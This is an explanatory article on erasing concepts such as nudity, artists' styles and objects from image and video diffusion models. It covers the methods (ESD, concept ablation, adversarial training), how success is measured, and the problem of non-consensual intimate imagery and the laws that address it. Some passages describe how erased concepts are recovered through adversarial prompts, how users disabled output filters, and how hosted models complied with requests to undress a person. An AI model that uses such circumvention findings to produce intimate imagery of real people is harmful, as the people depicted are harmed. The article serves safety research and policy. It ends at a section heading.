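# Removing learned concepts from image and video generation models

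## What does it mean to remove a concept from an image or video model?

Concept erasure changes a trained image or video generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing but keeps its other abilities. These generators turn a written prompt into a picture or a short clip. They learn from huge collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and pick up whatever those collections contain, including dogs, churches, the styles of living artists, the faces of real people, and pornography. Most research has been on Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on over 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that Stable Diffusion's makers kept the pictures that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate.

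In this field, a concept is anything a model can depict on request. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives examples ranging from the Eiffel Tower to "freedom" and "violence". The ability to draw the Eiffel Tower is somewhere in the model's parameters, also called weights, which are often billions of numbers with no separate entry for each concept. What it means to remove that ability depends on how the model uses these numbers to turn a sentence into a picture.

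### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder. The text encoder cuts a prompt, such as "a photo of a church", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. This encoder usually comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

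The program then fills a grid with random numbers. The grid is much smaller than the picture because generation happens on latents, which are compressed forms of pictures. This design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder learns beforehand to compress pictures into latents and restore them. The latent of a 256 by 256 pixel colour picture has 4,096 numbers, compared with 196,608 for the picture itself.

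The denoiser then takes the noisy grid, the current step number and the encoded prompt, and estimates the noise in the grid. The program subtracts a little of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner grid back into the denoiser. This commonly repeats about fifty times, with the early rounds settling the composition and the later ones the detail. The decoder then turns the finished latent grid into pixels.

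Training uses the same network on cases where the answer is known. The training program takes a real picture's latent, mixes in random noise ε, and adjusts the denoiser's weights to shrink the squared error

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where zₜ is the noisy latent at step t, c is the encoded caption and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate. Nothing in this objective mentions churches. The denoiser learns what a church looks like because that helps it to estimate the noise on pictures whose captions contain the word, and it learns nudity or a celebrity's face in the same way.

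### How the words reach the picture

The prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention, a type of layer in which each region of the picture draws information from each token of the prompt. Three matrices of learned weights do this. The query matrix W_Q turns the current state of each region into a query. The key matrix W_K turns each token into a key, and the value matrix W_V turns each token into a value. The layer then computes

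Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ scores how well each region's query matches each token's key. Softmax converts one region's scores into shares that add up to one, and the region receives the tokens' values mixed in those shares. A patch where a spire is forming might match "church" strongly and take in mostly that token's value.

In cross-attention, keys and values depend only on the text, which makes the matrices that produce them, W_K and W_V, attractive to edit. *TRACE* (2025) identifies these two matrices as what determines how textual concepts influence the image. But self-attention, through which regions of the picture draw on one another, can also contribute to a concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of a car made from different prompts.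 Cross-attention contributed to the car when the word "car" was in the prompt, while self-attention contributed whether the word was there or not.

Most generators also exaggerate the prompt's effect, using a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. An earlier technique had needed a separate image classifier to push pictures towards a label, hence the name. In classifier-free guidance the training program now and then blanks out the caption, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without. During generation the network makes both estimates at every step and the program combines them:

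guided estimate = ε̂(zₜ, ∅) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)]

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1, the formula gives the prompted estimate. If the network estimates one number in the grid as 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50.

The difference in brackets is the model's estimate of what the prompt adds. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified this difference tenfold and decoded it, the styles and attributes of the named concept were visible in the result. Reversing the sign of the difference pushes an image away from the concept, and much erasure research builds on this.

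### From U-Nets to transformers

The denoiser in early versions of Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) showed that a transformer, the architecture used in language models, could replace the U-Net. Its diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token, so a 32-by-32 latent cut into 2-by-2 patches becomes a sequence of 256 tokens. *Loopy* (2026) describes the design as widely used for large image and video models.

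Transformers can take in text in more than one way. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets them attend to each other, with separate weights for each kind. It still has matrices that produce keys and values from text, but after the first block the text representations they act on already contain image information. So an edit computed for the text encoder's fixed output does not carry over directly. Among video models, Alibaba's *Wan* (2025) keeps cross-attention, while HunyuanVideo 1.5, which *FrameForge* (2026) builds on, processes text and video tokens jointly.

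Many recent models train by flow matching, in which the network estimates a velocity along a path between image and noise, rather than the noise itself. In Stable Diffusion 3, this path is a straight line. In video models, the latent covers a series of frames, and self-attention links patches across time as well as space.

### The two goals

Removing a concept from an image or video model means changing the model so that it no longer produces the concept but still produces everything else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) defines the first goal formally: when a prompt includes the concept, the output must fall outside the set of images that typically represent it. Either goal is trivial alone, since a model that outputs a grey square for every prompt meets the first and an unedited model meets the second. Meeting both with one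 set of weights is difficult because concepts can share visual features. For example, nudity shares bodies, skin and poses with swimwear, medical images and classical painting.

Neither goal specifies what should appear instead of the removed concept. Many methods redirect the prompt to a harmless substitute, called an anchor concept. Kim and Qi give the example of redirecting "Van Gogh" to "artist". Many methods also use a preserve set, a list of concepts that the edit must leave unchanged. Whoever removes the concept must also decide how broadly to define it. For an artist's style, it may be enough that the artist's name no longer produces the style, but removing nudity must also work for prompts that never mention it.

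Removing a concept differs from machine unlearning in its original sense, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen particular training examples, but nobody can list the pictures that taught a model what nudity looks like. The word "removed" is also ambiguous. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that has lost the underlying knowledge from one that only avoids using it, and the two can look the same on an ordinary prompt.

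### Why not a filter?

Other safeguards leave the model unchanged. A prompt filter, for example, blocks requests that contain forbidden words, but it misses the many prompts that look innocent and still produce inappropriate images. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 real user prompts that were likely to yield such images, and automatic scoring rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. Stable Diffusion 1.4 nevertheless produced inappropriate images at rates from 34% to 52%, depending on the category.

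An output filter runs a classifier on the finished image and withholds the image if the classifier flags it. Stable Diffusion shipped with such a filter, but the code was public, so users could easily switch the filter off. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website generating images that the filter would have blocked.

Inference-time steering changes the image while the model is generating it. In Safe Latent Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues' method, the denoiser makes a third estimate at each step, based on a text description of unwanted content, and the program pushes the image away from that content wherever the image is moving toward it. At its strongest setting, this cut the share of images that classifiers judged inappropriate from 39% to 9%, and the researchers suspected that most of the remaining 9% were false alarms. But steering relies on what the model has learned about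 the unwanted content, so that knowledge has to stay in the model.

Any of these safeguards can help when a model runs on a company's own servers, since users have no access to the code. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model can leave out a filter or steering step, but an erasure is part of the weights file itself. (Kim and Qi count steering as a branch of concept erasure, but here erasure means only a change to the parameters.) Even so, Lu and colleagues recovered erased concepts by several routes, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) is about how fragile erasures are when someone trains the model further. Gandikota and colleagues went too far in 2023 when they concluded that their edit made weights safe to distribute and could not be circumvented even by someone who held them.

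### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually test the removal of explicit content by running the edited model on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts from Schramowski and colleagues, and counting the exposed body parts flagged by a detector called NudeNet. The prompts span seven categories, including hate, violence and self-harm, so many have nothing to do with sex. Using Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts before their edit and 134 after it.

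Such totals are hard to compare between papers because detection settings differ. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209 detections on the same model and the same number of prompts, using six categories of body part and a confidence threshold of 0.75. *Erased but Recoverable* uses a threshold of 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8.

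The choice of categories can be more misleading. *ScaleErasure* (2026) tests a different kind of image generator, and the unedited model's "nudity" total of 1,042 detections includes 485 armpits and 31 feet. UCE, one of the methods compared, reduced the total to 646, but most of the drop was in armpit detections. Detections of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303, and those of female genitalia rose from 2 to 13.

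NudeNet also produces both false positives and false negatives, as *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found in a manual review of 1,800 detected items. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 outputs from an edited model under attack, while a stricter protocol that looks for recognisable explicit anatomy found none. Both the editing method and the stricter protocol were the paper's own, and the protocol had missed four of 19 true cases in calibration, so that zero should be treated with some caution. A low flag rate also doesn't show whether the picture still fits the rest of the prompt. Some researchers now add a multimodal language model as a second judge, as in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026).

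For objects and styles, researchers ask an image classifier whether the erased thing is still there. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten object classes, one at a time. On average the classifier's accuracy on the removed class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, and on the other nine classes from 78.2% to 63.2%. (Papers report this measure in both directions: Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" is the share of images that still show the concept, so lower is better.)

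A classifier can miss that a concept was only partly removed. Some of Gandikota and colleagues' edits removed only a distinctive feature, such as the crosses on churches, and left the larger concept intact. The choice of prompts matters even more. Lu and colleagues found that after a UCE edit, the classifier detected the erased concept in 4.4% of images from plain prompts, but in 71.2% after they searched for an input that would bring it back.

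The remaining two measures concern the second goal. CLIP score uses the CLIP network to rate how closely a picture matches its prompt, typically averaged over thousands of everyday captions from a dataset called COCO. This average changes very little and can miss damage to particular concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at two strengths, the edited models scored 0.1585 and 0.1586, compared with 0.1592 for the original model and 0.1561 for real photographs. But the stronger edit reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary objects by 14%, and the weaker one reduced it by 7%.

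The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a large batch of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. It does not check whether any single picture matches its prompt. FID can improve after an erasure. Gandikota and colleagues' weaker edit scored 13.68, compared with 14.50 for the original model, and they suggest this may be because COCO contains no nudity. Scores also vary with implementation details. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored 18.76 in its own paper and 25.29 when Gandikota and colleagues ran it. FID also does not track people's judgments of quality very well. That setting had a clearly worse FID than plain Stable Diffusion, but users rated its pictures as equal or better in quality 63.6% of the time.

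### From Stable Diffusion to video

Research on erasure grew quickly from 2023, the year after Stable Diffusion's release. Gandikota and colleagues' method, ESD, was among the first. Kim and Qi's survey lists 13 methods that fine-tune the model and seven that compute new weights directly, all from 2023 and 2024. Nearly all of them target the U-Net, its cross-attention layers or the CLIP text encoder.

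The move to transformers and flow matching disrupted this approach. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD in its original form was incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, and attributes this to how the newer model schedules its noise. ESD can still be adapted to flow matching. One of the baselines in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), a method for removing several concepts from flow-matching models, applies ESD's objective to velocities instead of noise.

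In early 2025, Alibaba released the weights of Wan, a capable video generator, in versions with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Anyone could then download and alter it, as they already could with Stable Diffusion. T2VUnlearning, a method for erasing concepts from text-to-video models, appeared that May, and by October 2026 *FADE* (2026) was erasing several concepts at once from video diffusion transformers.

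## Why is explicit imagery of real people hard to prevent?

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) here means AI-generated sexual images or videos of real people who did not agree to them. It is hard to prevent because it combines two things that a model can usually depict separately. A model that has learned what astronauts and horses look like can draw an astronaut riding a horse, even if no training picture showed one. Similarly, a model that can depict a particular woman and can depict nudity may combine the two, even if no nude picture of her has ever existed.

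Cross-attention helps explain how a model can produce explicit images of a real person. A name in the prompt can shape the face while other words shape the body, even if the name and those words never appeared in the same caption. Personalisation is the clearest example. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 technique that teaches an image model a new person from as few as three to five photographs, which can be ordinary ones from social media or a school yearbook. The model can then place that person in any scene a user describes.

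### What a developer could remove

A developer could try to remove the explicit content, the person, or only the combination of the two. Each choice also removes different legitimate uses.

Removing explicit content from a model prevents artists from generating nudes, doctors from generating anatomical pictures and consenting adults from generating erotica. People disagree about how much this matters. Kamachee and colleagues accept that explicit generation could have consensual and ethical uses. In the podcast interview *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles describes talking to 28 people from online communities that make sexual content with AI. Three spoke of making non-consensual intimate imagery, and several others had turned down requests for it. Others may have made it without saying so, but the interviews suggest that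 much of this activity involves no real person.

Removing a person from a model prevents it from depicting them in satire, news illustration, historical scenes and pictures that users want of themselves. The removal also has to be repeated for each person. A developer could instead remove all realistic people, but few would want a video generator that cannot show them.

Removing only the pairing of real people with explicit imagery would, in theory, sacrifice the least. The model could still draw invented people nude and real people clothed. The main loss would be explicit images of real people who had agreed to them, such as performers who license their own likeness. A picture doesn't show whether its subject consented, so the model would have to treat every real person as having refused. It would also need to distinguish real people from invented ones. Redmiles points out that there is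 almost no research on how well facial recognition works on generated faces, and that whether a picture counts as "you" can depend on whether the viewer is you, a friend or a stranger. The pairing is probably also the hardest thing to remove, because the model must still be able to generate real people and explicit imagery separately.

Developers can combine these targets. When OpenAI launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, and checked the output. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of specific people at scale. But OpenAI also kept the model on its own servers, so it's hard to say which measure prevented this.

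### Where a likeness comes from

Some likenesses come from the training data. A model trained on thousands of captioned photographs of an actor learns to connect the name with the face. Redmiles notes that a model trained heavily on one celebrity may also return a close lookalike in response to a generic prompt that doesn't name them, so users can make NCII by accident.

Users can add other likenesses after release by personalising the model. This often produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of add-on weights that people can share separately from the model. These files are difficult to withdraw once shared. In May 2025 a large platform for sharing models banned adapters designed to recreate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then archived more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another platform, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

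A likeness can also come from an input image. An image editor takes a picture and an instruction. An image-to-video system typically uses the picture as its first frame and generates the frames that follow. In both cases the user supplies the face, so the model doesn't need to have learned what the person looks like. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) describes how mobile apps let people with no technical skill do this. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps marketed for undressing people, but general-purpose apps can have the same ability.

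### Why erasing names does not protect private people

Erasing a list of celebrities affects only likenesses that the model learned in training. Most private people have no name that the model recognises, so there is nothing to erase. Instead, a user supplies photographs of them later. To block this, a developer would have to stop the model from learning new faces or copying a face from an input picture, but people use those same abilities to animate family photographs. Erasure only partly protects even the listed celebrities, because a user can upload a picture of them.

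For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) put image-editing demos on a large model-hosting platform for a week and logged what users submitted, returning an error message each time instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct submissions, only 3.6% involved a recognisable individual. Celebrities may well be more common where users type a name, since image editors attract people who bring their own photographs. The researchers also could not tell how many of the other people pictured were real.

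Removing explicit content from a model covers more cases than removing individual people's likenesses, because the model usually supplies the unclothed body, wherever the face came from. One edit can therefore protect an actor whose face the model learned in training, a classmate whose photographs were used to train an adapter, and a stranger in an uploaded picture.

Removing explicit content from a model still leaves gaps. Someone can swap a face onto an existing explicit picture without using the model to generate either the face or the explicit content. An adapter can restore a model's ability to generate explicit content, so the protection depends on how well the edit resists further training. Some abusive images contain no nudity. As Renée DiResta noted when interviewing Redmiles, a clothed person in a compromising scene may not have consented either, and may find it harder to get the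 image taken down.

### A few models and many applications

Kamachee and colleagues studied which video generators people use for explicit material. They searched three general and three explicit forums for the names of ten popular families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Two families made up about 86% of the search results in the explicit forums, compared with about 40% in the general ones. One of the two also accounted for 62% of the explicit models listed on a sharing platform and its unofficial archive, compared with 41% of the other models there.

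These figures are rough because they count mentions and listings rather than victims, and because the researchers assume that explicit use in general is a fair guide to NCII. Popularity also explains part of the concentration, since the leading family produced 94% of the explicit videos on the same sharing platform and 91% of the others.

The supply chain starts with a developer who releases the weights. Distribution platforms host them, and other people fine-tune them on explicit material and upload the altered versions, sometimes over several rounds. Application builders then add a simple interface, so the final user needs little more than a photograph. In September 2023, when the business dealt mainly in still images, 34 providers of synthetic NCII already drew over 24 million unique visitors, according to a count by the research firm Graphika that Kamachee and colleagues cite. There are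 far fewer developers and distribution platforms than people modifying models and applications built on them, so the researchers see the first two groups as the places to intervene.

Developers have reported little about what they do there. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for the same ten model families and looked for five kinds of measure.

| Measure | Families whose documents mention it |
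|---|---|
| Curating the training data | 4 of 10 |
| Fine-tuning, unlearning or protection against tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Evaluating the model for explicit or abusive output | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| A licence term on NCII | 5 of 10 |

All four mentions of data curation were shorter than a paragraph, and the researchers found no measures at all for two of the model families. No developer reported testing what a model could do after someone had fine-tuned it on harmful material. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, which mentioned some filtering and evaluation but not how much. Developers may have taken measures they didn't report, and the researchers read only documents available in English. Licence terms were the most common measure and probably the weakest, since a developer can hardly enforce them on someone running the model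 at home.

Unsafeguarded models are already on people's hard drives, but Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models still reduce harm, because inconvenience deters some people even if it doesn't stop the determined. They note that many perpetrators are minors, and they compare NCII with piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is loose, because anyone who has a working model can keep it. Redmiles also found that the communities she studied make misuse easier by training newcomers and shrinking large models to fit ordinary computers. Still, old models fall behind in quality, so what developers do with the next capable model should matter.

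### Grok and the hosted image editors

Models whose weights are not public can also produce explicit images of real people. In January 2026 users discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would turn ordinary photographs posted online into sexualised images of the people in them. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among those depicted. The images spread quickly on the social network X. Grok ran on xAI's own servers, so the company could have used any of the filters that fail once weights are public. But Kamachee and colleagues had noted in 2025 that xAI deliberately allowed its video generator to produce explicit material.

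The European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks before launching the feature in Europe. Data protection authorities in Ireland and the UK opened their own investigations, and Italy's issued a warning. These authorities treated the images as a possible unlawful use of personal data, not just as offensive content to moderate. xAI said it was adding technical controls, but in July Redmiles told DiResta and colleagues that she was still seeing many cases. Her group had reviewed the methods model providers use to stop such images and found none of them reliable.

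That same month, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the most prominent image editors on the hosting platform. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress her, with no attempt to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied. The researchers also used a language model to review the source code of popular demos on the platform. According to this review, 3% of the demos checked their output for explicit material, and none checked the prompt or the input picture.

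In the week-long logging experiment, 73% of submissions were sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person pictured, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the demos as sexual. It could also be too high, since users who got an error may have reworded and resubmitted their requests. In a letter of 30 July published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the platform was asked what review it carried out before such tools became public. A week later AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a hosted tool can produce NCII, so the platform could plausibly run such checks itself.

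### What the law asks of developers

The main US federal law on NCII, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, targets the people and sites that distribute it, not the models that produce it. The law may still discourage some people from making NCII. Forum moderators told Redmiles that the prospect of legal consequences helped them justify their rules.

Some US states go further. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1529* (2025), which became Act 827 in April 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly create or distribute a realistic fake of an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without that person's consent. The state's Attorney General can sue the developer of a prompt-based generator used to make such a fake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards", a term the Act does not define. Injured people can also sue the developer, under a clause that does not mention safeguards. A bill that the Utah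 Legislature passed in 2026 similarly makes generation services civilly liable, with a safe harbour for those that implement reasonable safeguards.

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. The prohibition on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) targets the combination of explicit imagery and real people. It covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Nudes of nobody identifiable, unrealistic art and medical uses with consent remain lawful.

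A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended for such material. Even without that intention, it can break the rule if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. This second test applies only if the output requires no "significant technical modification". The regulation does not specify whether loading a ready-made adapter is significant, which may matter a lot to open-weight developers.

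The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. It doesn't mention concept erasure, but the list is open-ended. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. A developer who relied on erasure would therefore need to show that it works against these attempts as well as plain prompts.

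## How does further training make a model stop drawing a concept?

Most erasure methods use fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning usually adds an ability by using examples of what the model should produce. Removing an ability is harder to specify, because someone has to decide what the model should produce instead. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), by Gandikota and colleagues, calculates the replacement from what the model has already learned about the concept. Researchers still build on ESD in 2026.

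### Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD starts from a formula for how the edited model should behave. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model generates image x, and P(c|x) the probability, according to that model, that x shows concept c. The edited model should follow

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

An image that clearly shows the concept has a large denominator, so it becomes less likely. The strength η sets how much less likely.

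A denoiser doesn't compute these probabilities. But its noise estimates do indicate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable, a direction known as the gradient of the log probability. Taking logarithms and then gradients of the formula gives

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η · ∇log P(c|x)

By Bayes' rule, the last gradient equals ∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x), the difference between what the model does with the prompt and without it. A result called Tweedie's formula makes each gradient proportional to a noise estimate, so estimates can replace the gradients:

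target = ε̂₀(zₜ, ∅) − η · [ε̂₀(zₜ, c) − ε̂₀(zₜ, ∅)]

Here ε̂₀ is the estimate made by a frozen copy of the original model. The term in brackets is the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, and the minus sign moves the target away from the concept.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one whose weights can change. The second copy partly denoises random noise, with the concept's name as its prompt. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that partly denoised picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two estimates into a target. The program then adjusts the second copy's weights to move its own estimate, given the name, closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated these steps 1,000 times, using one example each time. They needed only a word such as "nudity" and no training pictures.

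Suppose that for one number in the grid the frozen copy estimates 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The effect grows when someone generates a picture with a guidance scale of 7.5. Before the edit, the guided estimate was 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45. After it, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05. The prompt now pushes the picture away from the concept as strongly as it used to push towards it. (This assumes that the unprompted estimate stays at 0.2, which ESD's objective doesn't enforce.)

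A larger η removes more of the concept but also makes the model worse at drawing other things. When η was raised from 1 to 10, the share of nudity that the edit removed rose from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects rose from 7% to 34%.

### Which layers to train

Training toward the same target can change different parts of the denoiser. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it suppresses the concept mainly when the prompt refers to it. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it.

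Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for erasing artists' styles. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed some features of other artists' styles, while ESD-x mostly preserved those styles. They also asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by a particular artist. Imitations averaged 3.21 from the original model, 1.12 after ESD-x had erased that artist, and 2.92 after it had erased a different artist.

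Removing nudity requires ESD-u, because many prompts that produce nudity don't mention it. For prompts in the sexual category of I2P, classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images, compared with 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u, both at η = 3.

ESD-x's effect extends somewhat beyond the exact words it trains on. Researchers erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", one at a time, and then asked for the tower by name. It appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in an average of 38 after the edits. ESD-u's results also varied by object. It almost eliminated French horns, but accuracy on the nine other objects fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Churches still appeared in 54.2% of pictures after ESD-u was used to erase them. These figures come from 2023 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they are mainly of historical interest.

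### Choosing what to draw instead

ESD's target specifies what to avoid but not what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace an erased concept with something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. *CRCE* (2025) argues that ESD does not distinguish concepts related to the erased one from unrelated ones.

One early response, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, attributed ESD's unstable training to the guidance term. It trained the model to treat the concept like an empty prompt, which is the same as setting η to zero in the formula above. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat the concept like an anchor concept instead. For example, "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat" and "Van Gogh painting" becomes "painting". If the model's estimate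 for the anchor in the worked example were 0.35, the three methods would compare as follows.

| What the prompt is trained towards | Estimate with the prompt | After guidance of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| Away from the concept (ESD, η = 1) | −0.10 | −2.05 |
| The empty prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| An anchor | 0.35 | 1.325 |

When training replaces a concept with an anchor concept, prompts for the erased concept still produce sensible pictures. To erase Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them, and made a second version of each prompt with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". They then compared a noise-based and a model-based objective. The noise-based one pairs the cat pictures with the Grumpy Cat prompts and trains the model as if those captions were true. The model-based one adds noise to a cat picture and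 trains the model to predict the same noise for "Grumpy Cat" as for "cat". The model-based version learned faster and did less harm to similar concepts, such as other breeds of cat. Both versions also include ordinary training on "cat", because the word is part of "Grumpy Cat" and the edit could otherwise make the model worse at drawing cats.

The method took about five minutes per concept. It could also stop a model from reproducing particular training images. For eight prompts that had produced near-copies, the average share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. But the redirection affects only the training prompts and similar ones. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the model could still generate *The Starry Night* when asked for it by title.

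### Running training in reverse

Gradient ascent, a simpler method, adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on pictures of the unwanted concept, where ordinary training would reduce it. Kumari and colleagues tried this first. They stopped rewarding the error once it reached a fixed level and penalised large changes to the weights, but the pictures still degraded into noise as training continued. Erasing the Star Wars robot R2-D2 also damaged pictures of BB-8, a similar robot. A model can get R2-D2 wrong in many ways, and the objective doesn't favour the ones that do no other damage.

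The task vector method, as Lu and colleagues describe it, fine-tunes a model to produce the concept more often and then edits the original model's weights in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting that change from the original gives 0.47. The fine-tuning is ordinary training that doesn't maximise an error, and it should be stable. However, the method relies on opposite changes to the weights having opposite effects on the pictures, which is not guaranteed in a network this complicated.

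SalUn, from 2024, scores each weight by how strongly the forgetting objective responds to changes in it, and updates only the high-scoring weights. According to Kim and Qi, the aim is to forget as much as possible with few side effects. In a 2026 comparison described below, SalUn forgot well but had by far the worst image quality.

### Training against hard prompts

AdvUnlearn, also from 2024, repeatedly searches for an input that brings the erased concept back, then trains the model to erase the concept for that input too. Kim and Qi list it among the methods that fine-tune the CLIP text encoder instead of the denoiser.

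STEREO removes a concept in two stages. The first collects adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimised to recover the concept. The second makes the final edit by fine-tuning the model with a compositional objective, which combines noise estimates for several prompts into one target, much as ESD combines two. The goal is for the model to resist adversarial prompts without losing its other abilities.

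Searching for adversarial inputs takes computing time, and training against them can erase concepts the model should keep. For example, an input that produces a garbage truck may also produce a street and a driver, so the model can lose those as well.

### Varied contexts in place of bare keywords

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, argue that a bare keyword is a poor description of a concept. When they added a moderate level of random noise to the encoded prompt "a photo of Church", an image classifier still ranked "church" among its top five labels for 91% of the pictures. An edit trained on one exact encoding can therefore leave many nearby ones unchanged.

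The obvious remedy is to train on more varied prompts, but this can make the damage worse. Suppose the erased prompt is "Henry Cavill waving" and the target is simply "a man". The training then erases the waving along with the actor. Pham and colleagues put the same context on both sides, so that "Henry Cavill waving" moves towards "a man waving". If k is the context, e the erased concept and a the anchor, the objective is to shrink

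‖ε̂(zₜ, k + e) − ε̂₀(zₜ, k + a)‖²

The two prompts differ only in the part that should change. A language model writes the contexts, and most of the experiments use 20 sets of prompts per concept.

One test of this erased five kinds of object from one model. With plain ESD, the erased objects were absent from 89.1% of the pictures whose prompts named them, and the classifier recognised other objects 47.0% of the time. Adding varied prompts only for the erased objects raised their absence rate to 98.7% but cut recognition of other objects to 35.0%. Using matched contexts for both the erased objects and those to be kept gave rates of 95.4% and 73.0%. AdvUnlearn erased the five objects completely, but other objects were recognised only 45.9% of the time. Matched contexts raised that to 73.2% with little loss of erasure.

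Matched contexts also helped ESD remove nudity. NudeNet made 266 detections of exposed female breasts with the unedited model, 128 with plain ESD and 72 with ESD using matched contexts. Across 50 comparisons covering several methods and kinds of concept, the version with matched contexts was better in 37, tied in six and worse in seven. Making the contexts longer helped only up to a point, and the most complex ones made erasure weaker.

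### Changing only the text encoder

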